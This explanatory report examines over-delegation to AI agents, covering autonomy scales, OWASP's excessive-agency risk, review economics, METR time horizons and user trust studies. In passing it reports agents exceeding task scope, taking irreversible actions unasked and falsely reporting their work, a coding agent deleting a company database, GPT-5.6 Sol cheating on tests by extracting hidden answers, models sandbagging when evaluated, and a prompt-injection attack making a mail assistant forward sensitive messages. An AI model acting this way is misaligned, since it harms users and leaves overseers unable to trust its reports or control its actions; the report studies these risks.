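# Giving AI systems too much authority: why people over-delegate and how limits can be set

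## What it means to give an AI system authority

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as files, accounts or websites. Agents write and run code, book travel, answer customers and manage inboxes. The delegator is the person or organisation that gives an agent its task, its access and its authority, meaning permission to act on the delegator's behalf. A company delegates authority when it connects an agent to its customer records, and a public body does something similar when it lets software decide claims. Over-delegation is granting more authority than is justified by the system's reliability and the harm its errors could cause. Under-delegation is the opposite error, withholding authority that the system could use at a net benefit.

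Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* treats delegation as a relation that comes from organisations, in which one party authorises another to act for it and still has to live with the consequences. The delegating party gains skill and attention that it lacks, but gives up some direct control. Mateescu separates assistive systems, which support a decision and leave the action to a person, from agentic systems, which carry out the action themselves. A chatbot that suggests a reply to an email is assistive. It becomes agentic when someone gives it access to the mail account and permission to send replies.

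### Capability, authority, autonomy and reliability

Suppose a woman connects an AI agent to her crowded inbox. For the first month, the agent only sorts her mail into folders. Then she lets it draft replies, later send them, and eventually delete whatever it classifies as junk.

Capability is what the system is able to do. It hardly changed in this story, because the model behind the agent could have written a passable reply on the first day, but the agent's authority grew. Autonomy is how far the agent acts without a person deciding or approving each step. It is separate from authority, since she might allow the agent to send mail and still insist on reading every message first. Reliability is how often the agent does a given kind of task correctly under the conditions in which she uses it. It can differ from one kind of task to another, so a good month of sorting newsletters is weak evidence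 that the agent can tell which messages are safe to delete.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can choose how often an agent must consult its user without changing the model or its tools. Even a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They contrast this with an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which has high autonomy because it runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

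*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) builds a similar separation into an authorisation scheme called TGP. One setting controls whether an agent may take part in an action, and another controls how independently the action may go ahead. The second setting has five levels. At the first, the agent only observes. At the second, it may analyse and propose. At the third, it may act once a person or an equivalent outside check has confirmed. At the fourth, it may act alone within fixed bounds, and at the fifth, it may also delegate some of its authority to other agents.

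The email agent's new powers also differ in reversibility, or how fully and easily someone can undo an action's effects. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) class drafting an email as reversible and sending it to an outsider as irreversible, and they want stricter limits on irreversible actions. The owner of the inbox can fix a wrong label in a few seconds. A deleted message may stay in the trash for weeks or disappear at once, depending on a setting she may never have looked at. Tomašev and colleagues also list verifiability, the difficulty and cost of checking a result. The owner can check a label at a glance, but she has to read the thread to check a reply.

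### What a vague instruction hands over

A user who tells an AI agent to "keep my inbox under control" hasn't said whether to archive or delete old mail, or whether a message from the accountant needs an answer today. An ordinary mail filter makes no such decisions, because it applies a rule that somebody wrote out. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) argue in *Babysitting AI Agents* that users who delegate in everyday language unavoidably give the agent discretion over how to do the task, because their instructions never spell out every step. The agent has to interpret the request, choose its actions and decide how to report on them afterwards.

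A human assistant who is unsure about an instruction will often ask. Tomašev and colleagues use a term from organisation theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. They think this zone is wide in current AI systems, which comply with any request that doesn't trigger their safety training or conflict with their system instructions. They would prefer agents to stop and ask when a request is ambiguous. Handing a decision back to a person in this way is called escalation.

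Mittal and colleagues looked for cases where agents had used their discretion badly in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They counted conduct that departed from what the user expected and left out tasks the agent was unable to do. Their classifier, which they checked against human annotators, found 4,367 posts containing 6,623 such failures. In 7.5% of these, the agent acted outside the scope of the task. In 4.2%, it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking (under-escalation), and in 1.2%, it asked when it didn't need to (over-escalation). In 10.3%, it gave a false account of what it had done, so an agent's discretion over what it reports also matters.

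Those percentages describe complaints on Reddit, mostly from communities interested in coding or in running models. The researchers also showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users and asked which failures they had met themselves. The resulting ranking bore no relation to the one from Reddit. Only 14 to 17 people judged each kind of failure, so the survey gives rough estimates at best. Users thought the failures they rated as more severe were also harder to notice, which complicates any plan to grant broad discretion and watch for trouble.

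### Too many functions, too many permissions, too much autonomy

The most widely used account of giving an AI system too much authority comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers applications built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind most current agents. It defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets an application take damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output from the model, whatever made the model go wrong. The entry lists three causes of this weakness.

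An agent has excessive functionality when its tools can do things its task does not need. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents might pick a ready-made plugin that can also modify and delete them. Or the developer might try out a plugin, switch to a better one, and leave the old one connected.

A tool has excessive permissions when the account or credential it uses to reach other systems allows more than its task requires. A tool meant only to read data may log in to a database with an identity that can also update and delete records. A tool meant to open one user's files may log in with a privileged account that can open everyone's. Permissions are easily confused with functionality. In the inbox example, the delete command in the agent's mail tool is the functionality, and the mail service's acceptance of that command from the agent is the permission. Broad permissions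 make a small mistake more damaging, as with the coding agent that deleted the database of the software company PocketOS.

An AI system has excessive autonomy when it can take high-impact actions unchecked, even if the tool and its access both suit the task. OWASP's example is an application that deletes a user's documents without asking them to confirm.

OWASP describes a mailbox attack that involves all three. An assistant that summarises a person's incoming mail only needs to read it, but its plugin can also send mail. An attacker writes an email that tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. A plugin that can only read mail would stop the attack. So would logging in to the mail service with read-only access, or making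 the user press "send" on every message. The first two limits work even if nobody is paying attention, but the "send" button works only if the user looks at the draft. The button is an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Answering many of these prompts wears down a person's attention, which is called approval fatigue.

OWASP's advice on functions and permissions applies an old security rule, least privilege, under which a user or program gets only the access its task requires. OWASP has since added a principle of "least agency", according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. Under this principle, an agent should have the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

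Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the edition of the list that OWASP published in August 2026. The three causes stayed the same. According to OWASP (2026), the new edition draws on thousands of real incidents. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security firm that supports the project, said that expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. However, Zenity sells security for agents, and the ranking does not measure how often agents do damage.

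OWASP measures excess against what the task needs, but that test misses some cases. The owner of the inbox wants her junk mail deleted, so the task needs the delete function. If the agent mistakes one invoice in fifty for junk, the grant may still be too large, because how much authority she can justify depends on how often the agent errs and how much the errors harm her.

### Scales of autonomy

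Engineers were grading how people and machines divide work long before AI agents existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and set out a ten-level scale that runs from the person making nearly all the decisions to the computer making nearly all of them.

A single ladder gives one number to a job that has several parts. To help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own degree of automation. The email agent, for example, may read and classify every message unaided while its owner chooses the reply. They also observed that automation changes people's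 work as well as replacing some of it. A person who no longer writes her own replies, for instance, now has to check the agent's.

Feng and colleagues describe the user's role instead of the machine's. They take one agent, with the same model, tools and request, and show how it would behave at five levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organisation's in-house agents by risk, has adopted these levels and calls for more rigorous controls at the higher ones. Applied to the inbox, they look like this:

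| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What control the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Summarises a message or suggests a label when she asks | She plans the work and approves every action |
| 2. Collaborator | Works through newsletters while she handles clients | She can edit its drafts or take over its work |
| 3. Consultant | Runs the inbox and asks about her preferences | She can comment, request changes and pause it |
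| 4. Approver | Runs the inbox, and stops only when stuck or before it sends or deletes | She says yes or no |
| 5. Observer | Sorts, sends and deletes unasked | She can read the log and switch the agent off |

The agent is at level 4 when she must click to approve each message it sends or deletes. If she removes that step, it moves to level 5, although its tools and permissions stay the same. The agent's level in the first month is harder to determine. If it filed her mail without asking and she only looked at the folders, it was already close to level 5 for filing, even though it had very little authority. It therefore seems more useful to assign a level to each action than to the agent as a whole.

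The gap between approver and observer can also be smaller than their numbering implies. Feng and colleagues note that if an agent needs only a simple approval to go ahead, its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs none. They leave open how an agent could reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to bring to its user. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several such scales, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

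### Relying too much and relying too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished two errors in how people use automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

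Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, which often result from ignoring how rare the target event is. Suppose the email agent also warns of fraudulent messages, catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one message in a thousand is fraudulent, then 10,000 messages contain 10 frauds. The agent flags nearly all of those, plus about 100 honest messages, so roughly ten in eleven warnings are false. Its owner will probably turn the warnings off, even though the detector is good. Parasuraman and Riley also describe automation abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the people who must work with the result. Abuse can lead those people to misuse or disuse the automation.

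Misuse and disuse are about how far a person relies on a system, while over- and under-delegation are about what the person lets it do. A person can rely too much on an agent that has hardly any authority, for example by accepting every label it produces without checking. Automation bias is a common form of overreliance in which people tend to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a system and how reliable it is. Tomašev and colleagues consider it hard to achieve, partly because current models are prone to overconfidence even when wrong, and partly because people can quickly withdraw their trust after an unexpected error. The same user may therefore go from relying too much on a system to relying on it too little within a week.

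Under-delegation is harder to notice than over-delegation because the hours an agent could have saved don't appear in incident reports. But refusing to delegate is an error only if the system would have done more good than harm. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user whose agent strayed from instructions so often that supervising it took several times longer than doing the work by hand. If that account is accurate, taking the work back was the right decision.

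## How much authority a system's reliability justifies

Deciding whether a system would do more good than harm is partly arithmetic. The person delegating has to weigh what the system saves against how often it errs and how much harm an error does, then decide whether it is worth paying someone to check the work. Rough estimates settle many cases, even though nobody knows these quantities exactly, because a wrong bank transfer can do thousands of times more harm than a wrong label on an email.

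### When checking an action is worth the cost

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. Let e be its error rate, the share of payments it gets wrong, and let L be the average loss from a wrong payment. If nobody checks the payments, errors cost the company an average of e × L per payment, which is the expected loss. Letting the agent pay alone makes sense only if it saves the company more than that.

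The company can also have someone approve each payment. Let c be the cost of one review and d the share of errors that the reviewer catches. The reviews then prevent a loss of e × d × L per payment, so they are worth having when

e × d × L > c

Suppose the agent gets one payment in 10,000 wrong, a wrong payment costs $50,000, and a review costs $2. The expected loss is $5 per payment. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors saves $4.50 per payment, which leaves the company $2.50 ahead after paying for the review. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, the rate in an experiment covered later under human approval, saves $0.68, which leaves the company $1.32 behind. With these figures, a reviewer has to catch at least 40% of errors to cover the cost of the review.

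Paying even a good reviewer can also be a waste of money if the agent is very reliable. At $2 a review, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors stops being worth it once the agent errs less than once in 22,500 payments. If the loss from a mistake, L, is ten times larger, mistakes have to be ten times rarer before the company can drop the review. Tomašev and colleagues call the severity of a failure the task's "criticality" and list it separately from uncertainty about whether the task will succeed. The distinction is useful because people sometimes assume that a rare error is also a minor one.

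Being able to reverse an action can change the answer more than a better reviewer would. If the company can reverse a wrong payment for $500, the expected loss falls from $5 to $0.05, and even a perfect reviewer would save only five cents. But someone has to notice the mistake in time. If the company notices nine mistakes in ten, the expected loss is about $0.55, mostly from the one it misses. A later part of this report covers ways to make actions reversible, along with restrictions on access.

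Reviewers also stop payments that were fine. Let f be the share of good payments that the reviewer wrongly blocks, and W the cost of each one in late fees and annoyed suppliers. Nearly all payments are good, so the condition becomes roughly

e × d × L > c + f × W

If the reviewer blocks 1% of good payments at a cost of $100 each, that adds $1 in costs per payment, and the company's gain drops from $2.50 to $1.50. If the reviewer blocks 3% of good payments, the reviews lose money, even though the reviewer still catches 90% of the errors.

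The company doesn't have to review every payment, either. Suppose nine-tenths of payments go to familiar suppliers for the usual amounts, and all the errors fall in the remaining tenth, where the error rate is 1 in 1,000. Reviewing only that tenth costs $0.20 per payment, averaged over all payments, and saves the same $4.50.

The alternative to the agent is often a clerk, who also makes mistakes. If the clerk gets one payment in 5,000 wrong, the expected loss is $10 per payment, twice the agent's, before counting wages. A company that keeps the agent away from payments because it sometimes errs is then under-delegating, at a cost of at least $5 per payment. If the clerk errs only once in 20,000 payments, the agent costs $2.50 more per payment in errors and has to save at least that much in labour to be worth using. The loss per error may also differ. A clerk who misreads an invoice usually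 makes one bad payment, whereas an agent working from a faulty rule might repeat the mistake with every supplier within hours.

Expected loss treats a $50,000 loss once in 10,000 payments as equal to a $5 loss on every payment. That works for a large company, but a firm with $30,000 in the bank couldn't cover the $50,000 loss, so it has good reason to pay more for review than the formula suggests. L should also include losses to other people, such as a supplier who misses payroll because the money went elsewhere. A delegator looking only at its own accounts will tend to leave those out.

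### How errors add up over a long task

An agent that books a trip or repairs a program takes many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each step has an independent probability e of error, the chance of completing n steps without an error is (1 − e)^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete a 50-step task without an error about 60% of the time. To do so 99% of the time, it could make only about one error in every 5,000 steps.

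Independence means that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. Agents violate this in two ways. An agent that runs its code, sees it fail and fixes it can make several errors and still finish the job, so with 99% reliability per step it may complete far more than 60% of its tasks. But one misunderstanding can also ruin every later step. If an agent has misread which folder it should clean up, it will keep deleting the wrong files. For a given average error rate, errors that cluster like this leave more tasks free of errors than the multiplication predicts, but they do more damage in the tasks that go wrong.

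There is some evidence that failures also bunch on particular tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports test results for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A delegator therefore can't infer much about any particular task from the average success rate of about one-half. Running the agent again helps only on tasks where its results vary. A delegator who could work out which tasks the agent always completes could hand those over with very little checking.

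METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on the problems separately. This makes sense for measuring difficulty, but if a delegator needs all thousand answers to be right, a single wrong answer still means failure.

### How many clean trials a low error rate needs

The supplier example assumed an error rate of 1 in 10,000, and a company would need many trials to establish that. An agent with an error rate of e has a (1 − e)^n chance of acting n times without an error. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, this chance falls to 5% after about 3,000 trials, and for higher rates it is lower. So 3,000 trials without an error give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one error occurs, the same confidence requires about 4,700 trials.

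The company needs about 30,000 payments without an error to support the claim of a 1 in 10,000 error rate, which would take 600 days at 50 payments a day. After 60 days it has only 3,000, so it can't rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate just under 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the expected loss would be nearly $50 per payment instead of $5, and even the reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors would save almost $6.80 per payment for a review that costs $2.

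That is the pessimistic end of the range. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, gives a middle estimate of about 1 in 3,000 after 3,000 clean trials. At that rate the weak reviewer saves about $2.27, slightly more than the review costs. The company may therefore be right to pay for reviews in the first months and drop them later, because by then it will know more about the agent's true error rate, even if that rate never changes.

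These calculations work only if the trials resemble the work the agent will do later. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate. People who learn what an agent is good at will give it more of that work, and its success rate will rise even if the agent is no better. The success rate can also fall without the agent getting worse, when people trust it enough to give it harder jobs.

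Attackers look for the rare input that makes an agent fail and send that one, so a record of three thousand honest invoices is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a forged invoice written to fool it. The record also becomes less useful when the underlying model is replaced with a new version, since nobody has watched the new version work.

Measuring reliability also requires knowing which trials were free of cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release, the result depended heavily on how the testers detected and counted cheating, which they defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. An automatic scorer that misses such cheating will record the run as a success. METR detected cheating at a higher rate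 than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup.

Models may also behave differently during tests. Tomašev and colleagues cite some experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated and others in which models deliberately underperformed. These experiments took place in controlled settings and don't establish that an ordinary office agent does the same, but they are a reason to give more weight to trials from real use, where a company can run them safely.

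### How the success rate changes the length of task

For a whole task, a delegator can start from the success rate and ask whether it is high enough. Let s be the chance of success, G the gain from a success and L the loss from a failure. Handing over the task pays when s × G is larger than (1 − s) × L, which is the same as

s / (1 − s) > L / G

Delegating a task to an agent is worthwhile on average only if the odds of success are greater than the ratio of the harm from a failure to the benefit from a success. If the harm equals the benefit, the agent has to succeed more than half the time. If the harm is four times the benefit, it has to succeed more than 80% of the time, and if the harm is 99 times the benefit, more than 99%.

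*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure of what AI agents can do, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR has skilled people attempt most of its tasks and times the successful attempts. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a person. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can safely run unattended.

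A model's time horizon is much shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. In results from late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* describes its 50% horizon as up to 16 hours. This figure is best taken as a minimum, because METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model's 80% horizon at about 4 hours.

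The formula for the odds can be used to estimate how much authority these figures justify. Mythos Preview's odds of success are 1 to 1 at 16 hours and 4 to 1 at 4 hours, so cutting the task length to a quarter multiplies the odds by four. If that pattern continued, the odds would reach 99 to 1 on tasks of just under ten minutes. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.5, whose two horizons are further apart, gives about seven seconds. Neither estimate is very reliable, since each extends a fitted curve far beyond the two points used here. But they do suggest that where mistakes are very damaging, an agent that can often finish two days' work may be fit to act alone only on quite short jobs.

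Marcus mainly objects that a 50% success rate is no evidence of reliable performance, and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar upward trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. This may well be right, but a delegator also needs to know how long the 99% horizon is, which hasn't been measured.

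Even the 50% horizon is uncertain for the newer models. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The test needs tasks hard enough that the model fails them, and METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few of those left.

The tasks also limit what a delegator can conclude, because nearly all are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A coding result therefore gives almost no guidance on whether an agent should handle insurance claims.

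Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that it is hard to say what anyone can learn from the measure. He draws on METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. A computer can score every task automatically, none involves dealing with other autonomous agents, and very few carry a penalty for mistakes. The last difference matters most for authority, because someone delegating work needs to know how an agent fails when mistakes do serious harm, as well as how often it fails in tests where they do little. Still, Witkin's broader dismissal seems too strong. The tests compare models on the same work, and they show the drop between 50% and 80%, which is useful to anyone who might take a 16-hour horizon to mean that an agent can be left alone for two working days.

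Figures from inside AI companies are closer to ordinary use. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A single level of authority for "research agents" would be too low for the monitoring and probably too high for the serving code.

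Naam used figures from OpenAI and similar ones from Google to estimate the longest real tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI estimate upward to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools, so it depends partly on his judgment. METR's estimates run to hours, partly because METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. That wouldn't explain the whole gap, because Naam calculates that the benchmark-based projections are more than 30 times the length of the companies' real tasks.

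Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's November 2026 update to its tests added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were weaker where the work called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, for example, its staff found none of the designs useful.

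OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily all the same, and the formula for the odds helps explain why. If an agent drafts some code and a researcher can run it and see within five minutes that it doesn't work, a failure wastes five minutes and a success saves hours, so a success rate of 46%, or far less, is enough. The same rate would be far too low for an agent that put its code straight into a live service. The acceptable success rate depends on what happens to the failures. A quick and dependable way to check results can therefore justify giving an agent hard tasks, while a person keeps the authority to put the results into effect.

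### What the economics of delegation adds

Economists have long studied delegation between people as the principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent, usually a person or firm, whose interests differ from the principal's. The agent may put its own interests first or withhold information, and the principal can't watch everything. The principal can respond by paying for results, monitoring the work or narrowing what the agent may decide.

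Tomašev and colleagues apply this to AI. They think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that a similar problem arises when designers give a system an imperfect objective or when it finds a way to score well without doing what they wanted. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tests looks like an example. Paying for results has no obvious equivalent for an AI agent, which has no wages to lose, so control depends mostly on monitoring and limits once the system is in use.

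Monitoring gets more expensive as the stakes rise. Tomašev and colleagues expect that for high-consequence tasks in critical fields, the cost of rigorous monitoring could make a person cheaper than an AI agent. In the supplier example, c was a flat $2, but an expert may need almost as long to check a difficult legal judgment as to make it. Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They ask how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, and expect the answer to vary with the task.

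*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss and a subordinate investigate several projects. Some would be disastrous, so neither wants to choose blindly. The boss has probability p of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability q. To the boss, her own best project is worth V and the subordinate's favourite is worth a × V, where a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests agree.

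If the boss keeps formal authority, she chooses her own favourite when she has found it. Otherwise she approves the proposal of an informed subordinate, since that is better for her on average than doing nothing. Before counting the cost of her effort, she can expect to gain

p × V + (1 − p) × q × a × V

Suppose p is 20% and q is 90%. The subordinate's choice then goes through 72% of the time, even though the boss signs everything. Someone who reads one in five of her email agent's drafts and sends the rest unread is in much the same position. She has the formal authority, but the agent has most of the real authority.

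If the boss gives up formal authority, the subordinate's choice prevails whenever he is informed, and her expected gain becomes

q × a × V + (1 − q) × p × V

Subtracting this from the earlier expression leaves p × q × (1 − a) × V, which can't be negative, so the boss never gains by giving up the final say if p and q are fixed. Aghion and Tirole's case for delegation depends on the subordinate's effort. If he knows she won't overrule him, he has more reason to investigate, so q rises, and this can outweigh her loss of control.

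This probably doesn't carry over to AI, because it isn't obvious that an AI agent searches harder when its user has promised not to overrule it. If q doesn't change, a delegator has little reason in the model to give up formal authority, though she may still give up real authority by not reading what she approves. The model also assumes that an informed subordinate knows exactly what each project is worth, while an AI agent can be confident and wrong. It leaves out what is lost while work waits for approval, which is often the best practical argument for letting an agent go ahead.

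Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) bring AI into this kind of model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. Their principal chooses whether an AI or a human employee makes a decision. They assume that the AI's choices are closer to what the principal wants, but that the employee needs a reason to put effort into learning about the options. An employee who expects the AI to decide has less reason to make that effort. When the principal needs it, she is therefore more likely to let the employee decide. She may also invest less in making the AI reliable, or adopt an AI that may be biased.

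That is a useful warning for a company whose staff supply knowledge that its AI lacks. But it assumes the AI is well aligned with the principal, and delegators are often unsure of that. The model is also about motivating an employee, and it doesn't address rare, severe errors or attackers who manipulate the AI.

The point about effort also applies to the review rule, which treated the share of errors caught as fixed. Suppose a clerk reviews 500 payments a day from the agent that errs once in 10,000. A wrong payment will reach her about once every 20 working days, and on the other days careful reading will turn up nothing. If her attention slips until she catches fewer than 40% of errors, her reviews cost more than they save, and the company may not find out until she misses an expensive error.

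## Why users trust an agent more than its record supports

A company that logs every payment its agent makes can at least estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. Most people who delegate to an agent keep no such record. Someone with a crowded inbox, for example, judges an agent by the part of its work they happen to see, and they see a smaller share as they hand over more.

### How trust grows from what the user can see

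Lee and See argue that trust guides people's reliance on automation when it is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, to understand completely. AI agents fit that description well. They also observe that people respond to technology socially. An agent that writes courteous, confident replies may therefore gain some trust from its manner, which is weak evidence of good judgment.

In the first weeks, the owner of the inbox checks nearly everything the agent does, finds the labels correct and stops checking. Then she lets it delete junk. Suppose one deletion in 20 is a mistake, and she learns of a mistake only when someone asks why she hasn't replied, which happens one time in ten. After 200 deletions, the agent has deleted ten messages she wanted, and she knows about one of them. As far as she can tell, the agent makes one mistake in 200 deletions, when the true rate is one in 20.

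If she now lets the agent send replies as well, she is relying on that inflated figure. She will probably check even less of its work and notice a smaller share of its errors, so the agent will look more reliable without having improved. Lee and See point out that reliance is often a matter of degree. This makes the process easy to miss, because each new permission is only slightly broader than the last one, which seemed to go well.

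A user's trust can match an agent's average reliability but still be wrong for each type of task. If the agent gets 99% of labels and 81% of deletions right, a user who believes it is "about 90% reliable" will check the labels too much and the deletions too little.

### An experiment on belief and delegation

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested how impressions of an AI system carry over from one kind of task to another. They recruited 240 American adults online and gave them three tasks with the same simulated assistant. They scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time when spotting grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and the order of the tasks varied. In each round, participants either answered for themselves or let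 the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time.

Participants carried part of their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task, it was three to four points higher at the start of the next. Someone who finished the picture task believing the AI was right 85% of the time would therefore start the grammar task at least 12 points more optimistic than someone who believed it was right 45% of the time, even though the AI got most of the grammar questions wrong.

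Someone who knows nothing else about an assistant can reasonably take good answers about pictures as a small sign of general quality, so Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating a complete reset of trust between tasks as the rational standard. But carrying trust over is still dangerous when the easy task comes first. It usually does, because people try an agent on something harmless before they trust it with something that matters.

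The experiment also measured how fast people learn from what they see. Bayes' rule gives the ideal size of each adjustment, which in this setting is

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of answers the person has seen, including this one. The weight the person gives to their starting belief, counted in answers, is n. Biswas and colleagues worked out n by asking people beforehand what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. Someone who starts at 70%, with a weight of nine answers, and then sees the AI get its first question wrong should move by (0 − 0.7) / 10, or down seven points to 63%. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as their own predictions implied, which would leave this person at about 66%.

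Slow learning also keeps people too doubtful for too long if they start out that way. But a good run on easy work can raise expectations for harder work, and because people learn slowly, several failures may not bring those expectations back down.

These beliefs affected whether people delegated. In an analysis that included both belief in the AI and self-confidence, a ten-point increase in belief raised the odds of delegating by about a fifth, while a ten-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about a seventh. Some of this belief came before the AI had answered anything. Participants' starting estimates were about eight points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. People who scored higher on AI literacy also started out more optimistic.

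Participants saw the correct answer after every round, but someone whose agent is working through a mailbox rarely gets that feedback. The experiment therefore probably overstates how well ordinary users learn from mistakes. The stakes were also small, and participants only had to choose between accepting the AI's answer and giving their own, so the exact numbers may not apply to an agent that works for an hour on its own.

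### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best evidence from real use, drawing on millions of interactions with the company's models. Part of the data comes from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code requires users to approve each action, but they can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

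Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Users with about ten sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It is also possible that people grow complacent, and that the extra interruptions make up for only part of the checking they have given up.

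Experience may not explain all of the difference between new and experienced users. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Anthropic also notes that the default settings push newcomers towards approving each action, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

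The rise in interruptions also doesn't account for the other way users stop an agent, refusing an approval prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users refuse 3% of these prompts. If each turn contains two prompts, a user who refuses 3% of them will refuse at least one in about 6% of turns. Switching to automatic approval removes all those refusals, and an increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns may not replace them. This calculation is rough because the 3% covers all users and refusals may come in clusters, but it shows that more interruptions don't necessarily mean more supervision.

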